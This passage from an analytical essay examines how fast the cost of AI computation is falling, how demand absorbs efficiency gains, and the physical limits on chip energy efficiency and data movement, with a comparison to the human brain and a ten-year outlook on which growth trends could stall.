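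In their best-known example, the price fell faster than average. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond at $0.30 a question. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes this as a roughly 725-fold decline in under 18 months. At the average rate, the price would have fallen about 47-fold in that time.

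Forecasts depend heavily on which rate is used. After two years, a job that initially cost $1,000 would cost about $6 at Roodman's rate and about $60 at the fourfold rate for computing costs. The fourfold rate is safer for estimating how many copies the same chips can run.

Even that rate may not last for any one ability. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching the highest range of GPQA scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold a year. Perhaps the cost of an ability falls quickly after a model first attains it, then more slowly once developers have found the easy savings. A cheap model may also match an older one on a benchmark but do worse at the work an employer needs.

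### How newer models and new demand use up the savings

Developers and customers often use efficiency gains to get better results rather than to save money. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running the newest models on benchmarks was rising three- to 18-fold a year, even as older abilities became cheaper. On GPQA Diamond, the odds of a correct answer rose about 3.7-fold a year among the models they studied, but only twofold when they held the cost of running the benchmark constant.

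The more computing power each job takes, the fewer AI workers can run on a given supply of it. Genewein and colleagues expect this problem to be worst in contests such as cyber-defence, where cheaper AI leads both attackers and defenders to use more of it.

Cheaper work also attracts more customers. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) argues that each tenfold fall in cost expands the market more than tenfold, so total energy use rises. Suppose an efficiency gain cuts the price by a factor k and use then grows by k^ε, where ε measures how strongly customers respond. The computing needed changes by a factor of

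k^(ε − 1)

If the price elasticity of demand (ε) is 1.2, a tenfold price cut leads to 16 times as much use and 1.6 times as much computing. If ε is 0.8, use still grows sixfold, but the computing needed falls by over a third. In November 2026, paid token use rose 79% while average prices fell 39%, which would imply an ε of about 1.2 if lower prices caused all of the rise. Use was already growing, so the true value may be lower.

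Higher demand doesn't cancel the gain in expertise, because more work gets done. But it may keep efficiency gains from shortening the queues for grid connections.

### The least energy a computation can take

Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information. A bit can hold a 0 or a 1, but after a circuit resets it, it holds a 0 whatever it held before. Two possible states have become one, and the laws of thermodynamics require a compensating increase in disorder elsewhere, which the circuit produces as heat. Landauer's limit gives the least heat per erased bit:

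E = k_B T ln 2

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule could erase about 350 billion billion bits.

Real chips use far more. The energies below come from Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, in femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules):

| Operation | Energy (fJ) | Multiple of Landauer's limit for one bit |
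|---|---|---|
| Switching one logic gate | 0.1–100 | 35,000 to 35 million |
| One 16-bit arithmetic operation | About 150 | 50 million |
| Moving a bit across a chip | 600 | 200 million |
| Reading a bit from memory | About 5,000 | 1.7 billion |

Part of the gap is unavoidable in practice. Heat jostles the electrons in a transistor, so a circuit that stored bits with only the minimum energy would make constant errors. Ho and colleagues estimate that reliable operation takes ten to 100 times more energy. An arithmetic operation also involves many transistors, and every signal has to charge a wire. Shrinking a transistor reduces the energy it needs, but the capacitance of each millimetre of wire hardly changes, so wires have used a growing share of a chip's power.

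Landauer's limit applies only to operations that destroy information. A reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run its steps backwards, could in principle use less energy, but engineers would have to redesign chips substantially to build one.

### The room left in conventional chips

Ho and colleagues estimate how efficient chips could become without such a change. They consider CMOS, the technology in almost all of today's processors, and add the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging wires:

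E = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Here N is the number of transistors switched in one 4-bit operation, and they assume one charged wire for each. They give every quantity a wide range:

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Energy per switch, Q | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| Switches per operation, N | 30 to 3,000 |
| Capacitance of wire, C | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre |
| Length of each wire, L | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
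| Voltage, V | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

If each range is represented by its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, switching and wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation, which allows roughly 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues drew thousands of random combinations of values from the ranges and found a typical maximum of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Their figure is lower because a single high value in a combination is enough to make the total energy large.

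If a 16-bit operation takes 16 times the energy of a 4-bit one, the estimated maximum at 16 bits is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹², which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement, with an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction. Lower precision also saves energy, but developers have already made much of that saving. Kimi K2.6, for instance, stores its weights at about 4 bits each.

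The energy efficiency of AI chips has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that pace, a 207-fold improvement from the H100's release in 2022 would take until about 2043. Conventional chips could reach their limit sooner, around 2033, if the possible improvement is only 40-fold, near the low end of the range, and efficiency rises by 40% a year, as the International Energy Agency says it recently has for the leading chips.

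Energy use limits how far the cost of computing can fall. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and five years of electricity for it cost about $3,000. Even if chips became free, the total cost would fall only 11-fold unless they also used less energy.

### Delays in moving data

No signal can travel faster than light, which travels 16 centimetres during one tick of an H100's clock. A chip can wait hundreds of ticks for data from across a data centre.

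These delays limit how fast a single instance can run. A model processes each token through a series of layers, and if it is spread over many chips, they have to exchange results. Suppose it has 60 layers and makes two exchanges per layer over two metres of cable. Each exchange takes at least ten nanoseconds, so the delay is at least 1.2 microseconds per token. Fetching the weights of Kimi K2.6 from a rack's memory takes 870 microseconds, over 700 times as long. Memory speed, which engineers can still improve, is therefore a much tighter limit today than the speed of light.

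Amdahl's law also limits the gain from adding more chips to a large training run, because the chips have to share their results before each new step. Genewein and colleagues warn that data movement could dominate as models grow, with diminishing returns unless engineers find new designs for memory and networks.

The number of instances hardly depends on any of this. Instances with separate tasks do not need to exchange data, so operators can add racks without slowing the existing ones.

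### The brain as a benchmark

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, or roughly half a kilowatt-hour a day. The estimates for a full rack of GB200 chips with heavy token use were 0.7 to 28 kilowatt-hours for a day's work by one AI worker, depending on how much it had to read. The brain therefore looks somewhat more efficient for short tasks and far more efficient for those with long inputs, and it also sees, moves a body and learns on the same power.

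Comparing operations per joule gives a similar result. If a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith considered more likely than not to be enough to match its abilities, it does 5 × 10^13 operations per joule, about 35 times as many as an H100. At 10^14 FLOP/s the brain's advantage would be less than fourfold, and at 10^17 it would be 3,500-fold.

The human brain achieves expert-level intelligence on about 20 watts, so no law of physics requires a data centre for it, but silicon may not be able to match that efficiency. The brain stores memories in the same connections that process signals, whereas a conventional chip spends much of its energy moving data between memory and processor. The brain also saves energy because its neurons are slow and most are silent at any moment.

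Engineers could imitate some of this with analogue circuits, which compute with continuously varying voltages instead of exact digits. Genewein and colleagues accept that analogue computing might in principle use less energy. But no two analogue circuits behave identically, so weights tuned to one might work badly on another. A developer who saved energy this way could therefore lose the ability to copy a model exactly, which is the main advantage of AI expertise over human expertise.

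### Which limits could bind within ten years

Continuing all three trends in effective compute for a decade would require some very large numbers:

| Source of growth | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|
| Spending on hardware | 9,500-fold |
| Computing per dollar | 58-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 59,000-fold |

Spending will hit its limit first. If it starts at about $1 trillion a year and grows 2.5-fold annually, it would exceed the world's economic output in the sixth year. Chip shortages and delays in connecting to the grid could slow this growth well before then.

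The trend in algorithms also looks unlikely to last ten years for a fixed ability, though no known law determines when it must end. If it did last that long, a model that now uses 300 billion FLOP per token would have to manage with about 5 million, enough to use only 2.5 million weights per token. Some of the gain could come from storing knowledge in weights that the model seldom uses and from learning to finish a job in fewer tokens, but it is hard to see how a model could work through a difficult diagnosis with so little computation.

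Conventional chips will probably not reach their energy limit within ten years, though they could if the pessimistic estimates are right. Landauer's limit is out of reach, because even at the maximum efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimate, a 16-bit operation would use as much energy as the limit requires for erasing about a million bits. The speed of light will continue to constrain the design of chips and training runs, but it will not cap the number of copies of a model that can run.

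If chips kept becoming 30% to 40% more efficient each year, operators who replaced their old chips could run about 14 to 29 times as many copies of the same model after ten years, even if algorithms stopped improving and data centres never got more power.
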